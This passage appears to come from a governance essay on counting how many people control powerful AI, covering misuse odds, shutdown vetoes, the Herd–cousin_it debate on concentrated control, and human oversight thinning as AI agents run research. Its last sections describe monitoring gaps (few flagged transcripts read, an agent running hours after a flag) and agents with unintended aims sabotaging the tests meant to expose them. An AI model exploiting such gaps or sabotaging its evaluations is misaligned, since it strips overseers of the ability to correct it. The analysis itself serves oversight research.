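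Requiring many approvals can't make up for unlimited access. A hundred people under a two-person rule are more dangerous here than five people who can each act alone. The risk from the five is 4.9 per cent, and the risk from the hundred falls below that only when four approvals are required, which brings it to 1.8 per cent. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has access, one person is enough to misuse the model, and the developer can't withdraw the access.

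The figures for joint action are rough. They are calculated as if any two willing people would find each other, which makes them too high, and as if nobody could pressure anyone else, which makes them too low for a workplace with a forceful boss.

The same arithmetic applies to a third number, the number of people who would know about an abuse, but here a larger number is better. If each of them has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the abuse, the chance of exposure is 41 per cent with 5 people and very nearly 100 per cent with 100. So a developer could let many employees read the records of how a model is used while allowing only a few to use it without safeguards.

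Bostrom and colleagues propose that individuals hold back unless the group would approve, for instance by majority vote, but they recognise that leaks are a difficult case for this rule. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, most of the others with access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imaginary vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak.

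*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. The misuse objection similarly shows that a single count of people isn't enough. A developer should report how many people can use a system, how many must agree to its use and how many would know about it.

### Vetoes in an emergency

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action that the others think necessary. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If shutting down a dangerous model required the consent of five people, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the shutdown would go ahead only 59 per cent of the time.

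Even when staff succeed in stopping an AI agent, they may do so late. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At Anthropic's usual pace of about 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take nearly two years, though staff would surely work faster in such a case.

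The remedy suggested earlier was to require several people to start something but only one to stop it, which makes mistaken stops more likely. If each of five people has a 1 per cent chance of ordering a mistaken stop in any given week, the chance of at least one within a year is 93 per cent. Short suspensions would make such mistakes easier to tolerate.

Another option is to decide in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a fixed level, so nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic. A developer could have a monitoring system suspend any agent that leaves its isolated environment. That would be faster than any committee, but it would leave one more decision to AI.

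The objection defeats any rule that just demands as many vetoes as possible. The count is still useful for orders to start something, provided the developer also reports how long a stop takes. In OpenAI's incident, the delay came after a reviewer had started looking at the problem.

### The case for concentrated control

Some people think a small number of controllers would be safer. In the LessWrong essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) considers a future superintelligence that obeys whoever controls it. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers did terrible things largely because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or heard only flattery. He argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get honest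 advice by asking for it. Over decades of security, such a person might become kinder.

If many people controlled AI that could invent new weapons, Herd expects the most vicious of them to have an advantage, because they would strike first. Preventing this might take surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power anyway. He doesn't call rule by one person safe, putting the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, and he would rather nobody built such a system without better plans.

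In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd debates a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it. cousin_it's best example is King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. His character was the same in both places, but he had far more power over the Congolese. Herd can reply that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need forced labour to get. cousin_it answers that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and that didn't protect them. He also expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, so they might never get honest advice.

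cousin_it argues that defences against weapons will improve too, so a virus made in one basement could be countered by a cure made in another. Herd's argument is stronger, because an attacker would need only one weapon that worked, while defenders would have to succeed against every kind.

However, Herd's own premises give reasons not to trust small groups now. He thinks competition for power makes people worse, and the leaders of frontier developers are competing hard. The security that might improve them would come only after one of them had won. He also thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, because an exceptionally bad person would be less likely to get full control. If any one candidate has a 5 per cent chance of being that bad, the risk is 5 per cent with a single ruler but about 0.7 per cent with three independently chosen people who decide by majority.

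In the comments, Herd described the two positions as compatible. Herd mainly wanted to keep takeover-capable AI from spreading to everyone, while cousin_it mainly wanted to prevent an elite from controlling everyone. Restricting access to a few people and requiring several of them to agree would partly serve both aims.

If Herd is right about human nature, control by one person might eventually be no cause for alarm, and counting people would then serve no purpose. But nobody has ever held such secure power, so the evidence is indirect, and he admits he is very uncertain. Misjudging a ruler nobody can remove would also be a very hard mistake to correct.

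### If nobody is in control

The count so far is based on the assumption that the system does what somebody tells it. Pistillo and colleagues describe how developers are handing AI research over to AI agents, first the work itself, then its review and finally the decisions. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results.

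People still decide whether to take major steps such as releasing a model, but they see very little of the work. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which implies that they read one in every one to two million transcripts overall. Anthropic also reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, which creates pressure to reduce human involvement further.

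If some of the company's AI agents had aims that nobody intended, they could train their successors to have the same aims and sabotage the tests meant to reveal those aims. The number of people in control might then be zero, regardless of the company's charter.

A count of zero can mean that nobody was needed to start a behaviour or, more dangerously, that nobody can stop the system. Grok looked up Musk's opinions without any instruction, but xAI could still tell it to stop. Measuring the smallest sufficient group doesn't distinguish a developer that has lost control of its system from a safe one, because both can list six named approvers even if only one developer's system obeys them.

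If a system no longer obeys anyone, this objection holds, and counting people fails as a measure. Technical work on making AI systems reliable and on containing the ones that aren't would help in that case, but rearranging votes or adding another trustee would not.

Before that point, counting can still show people losing control. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to list the decisions that only humans may make and report every case in which an agent made one. Their test with deliberately flawed proposals is also useful, because if the six approvers accept nearly everything the AI suggests, the number of people actually in control is already close to zero.

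### Market share under the same objections

Most of these objections also count against market share, as the table shows.

| Objection | Counting people | Market share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives outlast leaders | Amended: it detects abuses by individuals, not ordinary corporate harm | Applies, since smaller firms also want profit, but share is a better guide to wealth and lobbying |
| Outsiders restrain the company | Amended: outsiders count if they would learn of the order in time | Applies equally |
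| Companies can fake the number | Amended: only independent people count | Applies less, though the result depends on how one defines the market |
| Wider access brings misuse | Amended: access, agreement and knowledge need separate counts | Applies equally, since each new developer might release something dangerous |
| Vetoes delay an emergency stop | Amended: the count needs a stopping time beside it | Applies in another form, since many rivals are harder to stop than one |
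| Concentrated control may be safer | Defeated if the claim is true, which nobody has shown | Applies equally |
| Nobody may be in control | Defeated for a system that obeys no one | Applies equally |

Market share is harder to fake than a count of people. The law requires listed companies to hire outside auditors to check their sales figures, but no law yet requires an audit of such a count.
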